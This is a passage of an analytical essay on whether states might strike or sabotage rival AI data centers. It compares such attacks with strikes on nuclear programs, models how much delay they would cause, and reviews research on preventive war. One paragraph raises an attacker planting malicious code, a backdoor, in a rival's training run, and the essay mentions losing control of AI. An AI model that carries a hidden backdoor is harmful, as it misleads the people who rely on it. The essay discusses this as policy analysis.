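| Colossus 2, Tennessee | 946 | 1,531 by 2027 | SpaceXAI | SpaceXAI, Cursor, Anthropic |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | 824 | Under 1,531 | Oracle | OpenAI |
| Fairwater, Wisconsin | Under 824 | 2,263 by 2028 | Microsoft | OpenAI, Microsoft |
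| Stargate New Mexico | Under 824 | 1,750 by 2028 | Oracle | OpenAI |
| Hyperion, Louisiana | Under 824 | 1,632 by 2028 | Meta | Meta |

Destroying any one of these sites would leave most of the industry intact. Analysts often measure computing power in equivalents of the H100, a widely used Nvidia chip. Epoch AI expected Colossus 2 to reach about 1.1 million H100 equivalents in July 2026. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the world total at 17.1 million, so the site would have held at most about 6 percent, and probably less, because the total has kept growing. But the industry does not seem to be spreading out. The computing power of the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, about as fast as the world total or slightly faster.

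According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72 percent of the AI computing power added since 2022 is in the United States and about 10 percent is in China. A large Huawei data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has only about 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2. An attacker would therefore have much less to destroy in China than in the United States, but might not know where all of it was. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats the known figures for China as lower bounds because information about its computing infrastructure is so limited. American planners also had limited information about China's nuclear program in 1964, when they knew about the enrichment plant at Lanzhou but badly misjudged its importance.

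An attacker that wanted only to interrupt one training run might need to hit just one site. But it would have to know which site, and a large data center can run many jobs for several customers at once.

### What outsiders can see

Large data centers are easier to find than some secret nuclear plants. Syria hid its reactor from Israel for years, but the New Carlisle data center could not be hidden for long. Nearly all the electricity a computer uses turns into heat, so at full power New Carlisle's hardware gives off about forty times as much heat as Syria's reactor would have. Epoch AI finds such sites from satellite images, building permits, company announcements and news reports.

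Outside observers can learn much less about an AI program by looking at its data centers than inspectors can learn about a nuclear program by measuring its uranium. Before the June 2025 strikes, inspectors had verified about 98 percent of Iran's estimated stock of 60 percent enriched uranium. Epoch AI expects about four fifths of its estimates of how much power a data center could draw to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For the New Carlisle data center, the range is roughly 740 to 1,450 megawatts. Satellite images also cannot show whether the chips inside are training a new model or answering customers' questions.

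Chips are harder to count than buildings. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s into China by the end of 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of the country's computing power. Epoch AI notes that Chinese companies can also rent computing power in other countries, so even a perfect count of the chips in China would miss some of what they use.

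Researchers' ideas are even harder to observe. A better training method can produce a more capable model on the same chips, with no change that a satellite could detect. Computing power sets only a loose limit on what an AI can do, unlike the firm limit that uranium sets on how many bombs a state can build.

Nuclear programs were harder to monitor than this comparison suggests. The IAEA could weigh Iran's uranium only because Iran let inspectors in, and the timing of both the Soviet and the Chinese tests surprised Washington. American analysts misread China's program partly because they expected a plutonium bomb, and Delaney describes a similar risk with AI. Influential people in China seem more skeptical than their American counterparts that today's language models can lead to superintelligence. If they are wrong, China could watch the right data centers and still not recognize the danger.

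### No equivalent of a nuclear test

The Soviet test of 1949 and the Chinese test of 1964 left little doubt that each country could build a bomb. In Bas and Coe's model, the danger of preventive war ends at that point. The start-up of the Osirak reactor was an even more convenient marker, since Israeli leaders knew roughly when it would happen and wanted to bomb the reactor first.

There might never be a clear sign that an AI has become dangerous, because its capabilities could grow in small steps (the salami-slicing problem). A government that waited for clearer evidence might never find a moment that seemed to justify an attack. The period in which a rival might attack would also have no clear end, because no single achievement would convince the rival that it was too late.

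Nuclear programs also have blurred thresholds, since a government that wants to prevent a bomb has to strike before the test. In 2025 Netanyahu and American intelligence disagreed about the danger from Iran, but both could use the same measures, such as how much uranium Iran had and how far it was from weapons grade. There is no agreed measure of how close an AI program is to dominance.

### What would survive an attack

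Model weights would be even harder to destroy than Iran's enriched uranium, because a company can send complete copies to other sites. And while a kilogram of uranium can go into only one bomb, the same weights can run in many data centers at once.

A model's weights need chips to run on, so an attack on the chips could leave the model intact but force its owner to run fewer copies and train its successor more slowly. A rival that fears millions of copies doing research around the clock might therefore gain something from such an attack.

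An attacker might also try to make a rival distrust its own model. Delaney suggests that China could plant malicious code in an American training run, or merely claim to have done so. The United States might then hesitate to use the model for military work. Iran's engineers faced a milder version of this problem when Stuxnet fed them false readings, but they could replace the broken centrifuges and check the new ones. Finding hidden behavior in a large model could be much harder than checking a centrifuge.

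Much of the knowledge would also survive, in published papers and in the memories of staff. Iraq rebuilt on a far larger scale after Osirak because Saddam still had his scientists, including those he could release from prison. Soviet spies penetrated the Manhattan Project despite its strict security, and Toby Ord, who has studied the early nuclear period for lessons about AI, expects the key ideas behind powerful AI to leak at a similar rate (summarized in Hatz 2025, *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*). If so, an attack on one program would leave its methods available to others.

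Buildings and hardware take longer to replace. Iraq never replaced its Osirak reactor, but the largest AI data centers go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. That is fast for a project that uses as much power as a city.

### How much delay a loss of computing power would cause

A short calculation shows why destroying data centers might achieve less than one would expect. Suppose a country's total computing power grows 2.5 times a year. This is close to the recent worldwide trend, since Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about that fast since 2024. One attack destroys a share *f* of the total, but new chips continue to arrive on the old schedule. The country then regains its earlier level after

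ln(1 + *f*) / ln 2.5 years

Construction of new capacity might instead shrink in proportion to the loss, for example because investors and insurers become more cautious. The time in years is then −ln(1 − *f*) / ln 2.5. The last column of the table uses the first assumption but adds a year in which no new chips arrive, after which deliveries resume where they left off.

| Share of computing power destroyed | Chips arrive on the old schedule | Building shrinks in proportion to the loss | No new chips for a year, then the old schedule |
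|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3 months | 4 months | 15 months |
| 50% | 5 months | 9 months | 17 months |
| 90% | 8 months | 30 months | 20 months |

The delays in the first column are short because computing power is growing 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, about three fifths of the computing power in use is less than a year old, so factories could soon replace even a very large loss. American intelligence estimates imply that the 2025 strikes on Iran caused a similar delay of three to nine months. But to cause as long a delay in the United States, an attacker would have to destroy at least a quarter of the country's computing power, which would mean hitting many sites in a nuclear-armed country.

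Timing also works differently than it did at Osirak, where an early strike left Iraq with no plutonium to hide. Suppose a project needs 2.5 times as much computing power as the country has today and expects to have it in a year. If an attack destroys 90 percent of today's chips, the project will be only about four months late, because most of the chips it needs do not exist yet. An attack on data centers therefore achieves the most just before the project reaches its goal, when the attacker may not know how close it is. Attacking chip factories is most effective early on, but that is also when there is the least evidence of danger.

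The defender could also give its leading project a larger share of the computing power that survived. Epoch AI points out that much of the world's AI computing power is not used by the top AI companies. If a project used a fifth of the country's total and an attack destroyed half of everything, the government could restore the project to its former size at once by giving it two fifths of the remainder. If the attack destroyed 90 percent, the project would need everything that survived and about five weeks' worth of new chips.

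These figures are optimistic for the defender in some ways. A real attacker would aim at the leading project's own sites, and could attack again. Chips scattered among many companies may lack the fast connections that training requires, and new chips are useless without buildings, cooling and power. The example covers only computing power. Researchers could shorten the delay in what the AI can do by continuing to improve their methods after an attack, but having fewer chips for experiments would lengthen it.

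### Sites shared with ordinary customers

Neither Osirak nor the Syrian reactor supplied anyone with electricity, so destroying them did little immediate harm to ordinary Iraqis and Syrians. A data center that trains a frontier model may also serve hospitals, banks and shops. The nearest nuclear equivalent is a power station such as Bushehr, which Israel and the United States did not openly treat as a main target in either war with Iran.

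Private companies own most of these data centers. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that most frontier AI developers do not own the chips they use. Anthropic trains and runs its models at Amazon's New Carlisle site and also uses Colossus 2, which belongs to a competitor. An attacker trying to slow one company would probably hurt several others, including some that had nothing to do with the threat it feared.

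The data center may not be in the rival's country. G42, an Emirati company, owns a large data center that it is building in the United Arab Emirates for OpenAI. A government that bombed it to slow American AI would be attacking the UAE. Similarly, the United States might have to bomb a neutral country to destroy computers that a Chinese company was renting. Osirak raised a smaller version of this problem, since France had built the reactor and the raid killed a French technician, but the program was clearly Iraq's.

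This mixture of owners and users could make governments more reluctant to strike, because an attack would harm more people and anger more countries. The mixture could also make strikes easier to justify. If a company's data center does military work, an enemy can call it a military target, and Iran did so in March 2026.

### The data centers hit in the 2026 war

Iranian drones damaged three data centers belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing arm, in the first days of the war. AWS confirmed that drones directly struck two in the UAE and that another landed near a third in Bahrain, according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026). The strikes damaged buildings and cut power, and water from the firefighting did further harm, according to Chan (2026), in *Iran’s revenge*. Banks, payment services and delivery apps in the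 region suffered outages, but these were far smaller than the worldwide failures that faulty AWS software has caused in the past. Tom’s Hardware's *Amazon’s Middle East data centers damaged by Iran drone and missile attacks* reports that later attacks hit the sites again.

AWS divides each region into at least three zones, some distance apart, so that if one fails, the others can take over. The damage in Bahrain reached several zones, more than this design could withstand, according to InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026). In September, six months after the first strikes, AWS announced that it could not recover data that customers had stored only in Bahrain or only in one of the UAE zones. *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) adds that most customers had resumed work in other regions, using backups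 or data they could still reach. AWS was still replacing equipment and gave no date for restoring full service.

Iran was already at war when it attacked Amazon's data centers, and its Revolutionary Guards claimed that they had attacked Amazon for supporting the American military. Kahn (2026), in *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, reports that the US military runs some of its work on AWS, including intelligence work with Anthropic's model Claude, though nobody has shown that the strikes disrupted it. Iran was retaliating for help that it believed Amazon was already giving its enemy, and did not claim to be stopping an AI that might become dangerous years later. The attacks are therefore not evidence of a preventive motive, and Iraq's raids on Bushehr in the 1980s are a closer parallel than Osirak.

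Like those wartime raids, the attacks are more useful as evidence of what happens to the target. They are believed to be the first deliberate air strikes on data centers, and they show that fairly cheap weapons can disable one for months. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment explained that an attacker can shut down a whole site without hitting the computers, by knocking out some of the cooling equipment. The owners had fences and guards to stop intruders but no defense against drones. The UAE has since considered putting data centers underground, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*.

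The recovery also supports the argument about copied weights. Only customers with copies elsewhere kept their data, and an AI company would be very unlikely to keep its most valuable model in only one place. However, the damaged sites were ordinary cloud data centers with many small customers. A company that lost a thousand-megawatt training site might not find enough free chips elsewhere.

### Where the analogy is strongest

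Frontier AI depends on advanced chips much as a bomb program depends on fissile material. Iraq relied on France for its reactor, and Syria apparently relied on North Korea. Similarly, one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, and Nvidia-designed chips provide more than 60 percent of the world's AI computing power. An attacker could reasonably look for a weak point in the chip supply, and the table suggests that cutting it off for a year would often cause more delay than destroying half of the existing chips.

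TSMC is an awkward target because it belongs to neither of the main rivals and both depend on it. Israel lost none of its own nuclear capacity when it bombed Osirak, but the United States would destroy its own main source of AI chips if it attacked TSMC's factories. China has a stronger motive to attack because it has more reason to fear falling behind, but it would also suffer more, at least in proportion to the size of its economy. Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to disruptions in the supply of semiconductors, and it would also lose the foreign chips that smugglers bring in.

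The United States can also use this bottleneck without a military strike. Epoch AI expects Huawei, under American export controls, to produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Israel bombed Osirak only after pressure on France, the reactor's supplier, had failed. If chip controls keep working, Washington will have less reason to consider a strike on Chinese data centers. Beijing has no comparable control over American companies' chips.

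### Scholars on the nuclear analogy

Many researchers have used nuclear history to think about AI, mostly to design rules and institutions. Hatz reviewed 43 such works. Critics of the comparison object that a nuclear weapon has one narrow purpose, while AI has uses throughout the economy. They also argue that private companies lead AI, whereas governments controlled early nuclear work, and that no disaster comparable to Hiroshima has created agreement about AI's dangers.

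Several of the works compare chips with uranium, and some also identify where the comparison fails. Sastry and colleagues, whom Hatz cites, argue that governments can control chips because they are physical objects from a few suppliers. But chips would be harder for inspectors to detect than uranium because they are not radioactive. Anyone who obtains a released model's weights can also skip the difficult stage of training it, a shortcut with no real equivalent in nuclear technology. Mauricio Baker is more hopeful about inspections, and argues that they could work about as well as some nuclear inspections have if governments concentrate on chips and develop the methods in time.

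Hatz thinks the comparison can be useful even where the two technologies differ, because we can also learn from a nuclear policy that would fail for AI. One example is the Baruch Plan of 1946, in which the United States proposed international control of atomic energy. The Soviet Union refused because it saw the plan as an attempt to preserve the American lead. A country behind in AI might reject a treaty for the same reason, which would leave sabotage and strikes among its remaining options.

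Hatz also suspects that AI may change too quickly for any one nuclear comparison to stay useful. That concern also applies to comparisons with past strikes. If companies learn to train frontier models across many smaller sites, an attacker would face a target more like Iran's dispersed program, with far more sites to hit. If instead one site grows until no other can do the same work, Osirak will become a better guide than it is now.

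## Estimates of the risk of preventive attack over AI

Before attacking a rival's AI program, a government would consider what it had to fear from the program and how the rival might respond, as well as how easily it could damage the program. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by RAND researchers Burdette and Demelash (2025), considers these questions together. It concludes that the probability of war over AGI is low in absolute terms, and that a state would be more likely to start a war to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one.

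### Four variables and three scenarios

Burdette and Demelash assume that rapid progress toward AGI continues, and ask how leaders would react. Clark (2025) quotes their four variables in *Import AI 430*: the expected power shift, the effectiveness of different kinds of attack, the costs of each, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable. The fourth variable includes the fear that a stronger rival will make excessive demands, as in Fearon's 1995 model, so leaders can think conflict is inevitable without expecting an invasion.

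The size of the power shift depends partly on how quickly countries can put AGI to use. If it spreads slowly through economies and armed forces, a state that is behind can hope to catch up and has little reason to attack. The risk of attack is highest if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, and expect whichever country gets it first to keep its lead.

Burdette and Demelash applied their variables to three scenarios of how such pressures could lead to war. *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, a later version of the paper, reaches the same conclusions. Both versions are about war and military action. Covert sabotage is cheaper and easier to deny, so it could become common even if Burdette and Demelash are right that war is unlikely.

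The variables suggest why a state with a monopoly on AGI might be more dangerous than a state that is behind. The state with the monopoly would know what AGI could do, while a state that feared a rival's AGI would have to rely on forecasts. It might also be able to use AGI in the attack, for example to find weaknesses in its rival's computer networks. A state that was behind would be attacking a stronger opponent over an advantage that might never appear.

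### The American atomic monopoly as a check

From 1945 to 1949, only the United States had the atomic bomb, and a hostile rival was trying to build one. Burdette and Demelash consider this kind of situation more dangerous.

| Variable | American situation, 1945–49 | Did it favor an attack? |
|---|---|---|
| Expected power shift | Officials expected a Soviet bomb, though not as early as 1949 | Yes |
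| How well force would work | A committee of the Joint Chiefs concluded that atomic attacks on seventy cities would not defeat the Soviet Union | No |
| Cost | Soviet armies could have overrun most or all of Europe | No |
| Whether conflict seemed inevitable | Some officers and officials thought so, but Truman showed little interest in preventive war | Mixed |

On balance, the variables point to restraint, which is what happened. This is a weak test, because anyone filling in the table already knows the outcome, and the framework has no weights for combining the rows. The variables also fit the period that followed, when officials discussed preventive war more seriously as the American arsenal grew.

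Israel's record fits the finding about monopolies better. Israel is the only country in the Middle East with nuclear weapons, and it has bombed nuclear facilities in Iraq, Syria and Iran. But none of those three countries could retaliate with nuclear weapons, and neither could the Soviet Union before 1949. A state protecting a monopoly on AGI against China, Russia or the United States would face a nuclear-armed rival from the start. The historical cases therefore support the ranking less strongly than they support the judgment that war is unlikely.

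### Whether AGI could undo nuclear deterrence

The power shift that leaders fear may be much smaller than supporters of a race to AGI claim. Fearon, whose 1995 article explained how power shifts can cause wars, argues in the collection by Kreps and colleagues that neither AGI nor superintelligence is likely to free any country from the danger of nuclear retaliation.

Fearon, following the strategist Thomas Schelling, argues that nuclear weapons were revolutionary because they let a state destroy its enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has about 7 percent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy. Before 1945, a determined great power could have conquered such a country unless another great power protected it. North Korea's nuclear weapons now make it quite secure against invasion, and American superiority has not stopped it from building them.

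Fearon draws the same lesson for AGI, arguing that even if it made one country enormously richer, that country could not use its wealth to conquer a nuclear-armed rival. He compares war between great powers before 1945 to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. A crisis between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. A poorer country can win if it cares more about the outcome, as it probably would if its survival were at stake.

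A country could escape this situation only if AGI gave it either a nearly perfect defense or a first strike that destroyed all of its enemy's nuclear weapons. Such a strike would require finding and hitting submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores at almost the same moment. Thousands of steps would have to go right, and nobody could rehearse the whole operation under real conditions.

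Suppose the enemy has 200 weapons in separate places, and the attacker has a 99 percent chance of destroying each one. If the chances are independent, the attacker has only a 13 percent chance of destroying them all, and on average two survive. Even at 99.9 percent for each weapon, there is an 18 percent chance that at least one survives. The calculation doesn't include cyberattacks on the enemy's command system, which could disable many weapons at once. But Fearon expects the effect to be temporary, and he thinks countries can protect these systems by isolating them from outside networks.

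He thinks a perfect defense would be even harder to achieve. Attackers could use decoys and missiles that change course unpredictably. If missiles could no longer get through, attackers could smuggle small bombs into the enemy's cities or release underwater drones near its ports. Russia has already developed a long-range nuclear torpedo, Poseidon, apparently in part because it worries about American missile defenses.

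Fearon makes some exceptions. He accepts that little could be done about an AGI that controlled the minds of generals or whole populations, though he thinks this fanciful. He also thinks AGI could help a country seize territory that matters less to its nuclear-armed opponent. China, for example, might use better targeting to disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan.

Fearon's case is strong for countries with large, well-hidden arsenals, but it does not apply to countries without nuclear weapons. It also depends on governments having time to adapt. He expects a country whose arsenal became more vulnerable to respond with new weapons and better hiding places, but says the speed of its response would depend on politics and organization. If AI research sped up enormously, the threat might grow faster than a government could respond.

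If Fearon is right, a nuclear-armed country watching a rival approach AGI faces only a small shift in power, and its main reason for attacking largely disappears.

### Strikes based on mistaken fears

Leaders may fear for their arsenals even if Fearon is right. Miles Brundage, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, warns that a state could feel compelled to strike first if it believed a rival was close to neutralizing its nuclear deterrent. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) likewise argues that believing AGI brings a decisive advantage is enough to give states a motive for preventive war, especially if the leading state cannot credibly promise not to dominate the others.

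US officials had a similar debate about China's bomb. Robert Johnson's role in it resembled Fearon's in the current debate, because his studies gave officials reasons to think they could tolerate the danger.

Rendall and colleagues accept that fears of a disarming strike may be unjustified, but think such fears could still make states "quick on the trigger in a crisis". AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and existing tests measure its abilities poorly. Two governments could therefore disagree about which was stronger and go to war, each expecting to win. A government might also enter a confrontation without knowing that a cyberattack had already crippled its forces.

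These dangers come more from a crisis escalating than from a planned strike on a distant threat. Fearon, too, considers a deliberate first strike unlikely and worries more about mutual fear in a crisis. He and Rendall and colleagues differ mainly over how reassuring this is. Rendall and colleagues want the United States to avoid provoking a race, partly because China does not yet seem determined to start one. They also warn that a race could lead people to lose control of AI altogether, a danger that Fearon leaves aside.

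Clark points out that, given Burdette and Demelash's findings, telling leaders how powerful AGI could be may help them prepare for it but may also make them more willing to attack. Mueller advises a country that is ahead not to exaggerate what AGI will do for its military power. He admits that the American government has limited influence over such claims, because AI companies have strong reasons to attract investment with big claims.

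Mueller still thinks deterrence can work. States have often feared and hated one another without going to war, and leaders tend to avoid risks they recognize as large. China might not want to stop American progress. It could let the United States reach AGI first, steal or copy the results, and try to put them to better use. Chinese leaders might also doubt that the U.S. government could control an AGI built by a private company.

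### What shorter timelines change

In his 2025 chapter, Mueller did not expect AGI before the 2030s. He also assumed that countries would need more than a few years after that to spread it through their economies and armed forces. In the same collection, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe expected AGI in the early to mid-2030s. AI progress in 2026 has made these dates look late. Rendall and colleagues note that many people now expect AGI within a decade, and that a few think it already exists. AI experts surveyed in 2023 gave a 50% chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047.

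Mueller's main argument still holds if the date is earlier, because he thinks leaders' beliefs matter more than the actual pace of progress. But fast progress is likely to change those beliefs. It would also leave less time to protect nuclear forces, spread out data centers or negotiate inspections.

Sarah Kreps, who coauthored the main statistical studies of attacks on nuclear programs, argues in her collection with colleagues that the most dangerous period is before AGI, when states are unsure what their rivals can do. She concludes that a faster and more open race could make states safer. Brundage thinks speed itself is dangerous because competitors cut corners on safety and security. Kreps's argument also depends on the race being open, but a government that feared sabotage would have good reason to keep its progress secret.

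### The "suicide region"

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, which the finance researcher David Tan first released in December 2025, uses a formal model to argue against the common assumption that states will hold back from deploying a dangerous AI if the possible disaster is large enough. In the model, two players race to deploy AGI. The winner takes nearly everything, but if the AGI goes out of control, both suffer equally.

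In a simplified version of the argument, the prize is worth 100 and deploying costs 10. There is a 30 percent chance that the AGI goes out of control, which destroys the prize and costs each side 500.

| What happens | Expected result for one state |
|---|---|
| It deploys first | 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 500 − 10 = −90 |
| Its rival deploys first | −0.3 × 500 = −150 |
| Nobody deploys | 0 |

Both states would be better off if nobody deployed. But a state that expects its rival to deploy loses less by going first. More generally, if *p* is the chance of disaster, *V* the prize, *D* the damage and *I* the cost of deploying, going first is better when

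(1 − *p*)*V* − *pD* − *I* > −*pD*

The damage appears on both sides of the inequality and cancels out, leaving (1 − *p*)*V* > *I*. A worse disaster therefore does not change the decision. Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the conditions in which states deploy despite an expected loss. In the example, this region includes every value of *D* above 200. Tan concludes that the race would continue even after smaller AI disasters that served as warnings.

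This result depends heavily on the assumption that the rival will deploy anyway. If the rival instead deploys with probability *r* when the first state waits, waiting is worth −150*r*, and going first is better only if *r* is above 60 percent. If the damage were 1,000 instead of 500, *r* would have to be above 80 percent. The size of the disaster matters again because waiting gives both sides some chance of avoiding it.

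That helps explain why RAND's *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* reaches a more hopeful conclusion. In that model, safe development by both sides is stable if the harm from losing control of AGI would outweigh what a state could gain by building it first. Unlike Tan, who models a race already under way, RAND models the choice before a race begins. Which model fits depends on whether the United States and China already see each other as committed to racing. If Rendall and colleagues are right about China, the two countries could still reach the safe outcome in RAND's model.

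Tan's players can deploy or wait, but they cannot attack. Adding that option to the example makes sabotage look attractive. If a state could stop its rival's program for certain and then held back itself, it would accept any loss below 90 to avoid having to deploy. With damage of 1,000, it would accept any loss below 240. A shared danger that does not slow the race could therefore still give a state a strong reason to attack. But an attack that risked nuclear war could easily do the state more harm than it prevented.

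Tan proposes that states be liable for unsafe deployment and share the prize. In the example, neither side would gain by going first if the loser were sure to get more than about 43 percent of the prize. Sharing the prize resembles the old European practice of compensation. But as with other promises by rising states, a country that had won a decisive advantage could refuse to share, and nobody could easily force it to pay damages.

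*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models sabotage directly. In its simplest game, the United States and China both choose sabotage, even though they would grow fastest if they cooperated. Adding powerful new weapons, repeated play or the possibility of preemptive strikes makes the situation less stable. Cooperation becomes possible once the model includes the growing risks of misuse, loss of control and the spread of dangerous AI.

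### What players did in RAND's crisis games

RAND has also run games in which people act as senior American officials during an AI crisis. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on one scenario, Two Moonshots, in which players had to judge uncertain claims about what AI could do. American officials faced a similar problem in 1964, when they misjudged China's enrichment plant at Lanzhou.

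*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) summarizes four runs of a second scenario, Robot Insurgency, in which the question of who was responsible for an attack was central to the players' response. This matters for deterrence because a government cannot credibly threaten to punish an attacker it may never identify.

A handful of games cannot show how often real leaders would attack, because the players know nobody will die and the designers choose the crisis. Games are more useful for finding out what information officials would want but might not have. On this point, the two scenarios support the worry that leaders would have to act on guesses.

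### Ways to lower the risk

Mueller groups the ways to deter a preventive attack into "protect and preempt", "threaten and respond", and "reassure and reward". The table compares these with two other proposals and gives a similar historical case for each.

| Proposal | How it is meant to work | Similar historical case | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protect and preempt | An attack looks unlikely to succeed | Iran's enrichment plant inside a mountain at Fordow | The United States bombed it anyway in 2025 |
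| Threaten and respond | An attack looks too costly | North Korea in 1994 | The United States did not attack |
| Reassure and reward | Peace looks better than attacking | The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran | It limited the program until the United States withdrew |
| Rideout | The country can withstand attacks and counter new weapons | American and Soviet nuclear forces built to survive a first strike | Neither side attacked the other |
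| Demonstrating restraint | Rivals have less to fear from the leading state | The American offer of international atomic control in 1946 | The Soviet Union refused |

**Protection** includes air defenses, hidden sites, stronger buildings and spare capacity. The defender pays for most of this in advance, and an attacker can look for whatever remains exposed. Mueller adds that a low chance of success deters a rival only if it has much to lose by trying. Otherwise it might as well attack, which is a particular problem with cyberattacks. He also counts attacks on the enemy's weapons as protection, but warns that these could start a major war.

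Threats of retaliation may be cheaper, since the United States and China already have the forces to carry them out. Their nuclear weapons probably deter a large, open attack on AI facilities but would be much less likely to deter a small or secret one. Threatening only the attacker's own AI program may not be enough, because a state that was losing the race might gladly give up its weaker program to destroy the leader's. Threats of wider punishment avoid this problem, but the attacker may not believe them.

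**Reassurance** addresses the fear that makes a state want to attack. Mueller cites Japan as a warning, since it started a disastrous war in 1941 partly because its leaders thought the alternative was worse. He suggests reassuring rivals by sharing some technology, letting them see more of the work, or even leaving AI facilities open to attack. Rewards work best if they continue only while both sides behave well. The Iran deal was built partly on this idea, and its collapse shows that the country offering the reward can also break the agreement.

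These approaches can conflict. A country cannot make its data centers both as safe as possible and vulnerable enough to reassure its rivals. Sharing technology may reduce a rival's fear but also help it prepare an attack. Mueller favors measures that cause few of these conflicts, such as spare capacity and better ways to identify attackers.

Frelinger and Mueller propose a strategy called Rideout, which aims to build resilience rather than to win the AI race or slow it down. It would make the American AI industry harder to disrupt and develop defenses against an enemy's new AI-enabled weapons. The strategy draws on the Cold War, when each superpower made its nuclear forces more secure and so had less reason to fear a surprise attack. The same approach to AI would take some pressure off a country that was behind, because it could expect to survive a rival's breakthrough, but it would do less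 to reassure that country's rivals.

Patell and Guest look for ways the United States could show that it would not use a decisive advantage to threaten its rivals' survival. Their point about fixed financial penalties shows how hard this could be. A penalty of $1 trillion is about 3 percent of a year's output in a $30 trillion economy, but only 0.3 percent if the economy grows tenfold. A penalty set as a share of output would grow with the economy, but rivals would still need a way to collect it from a country that had become far stronger than they were.

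The closest precedent for such restraint by a leading state is the Baruch Plan of 1946. If the United States promised restraint while continuing to build more powerful AI, China might be as suspicious as the Soviet Union was then.
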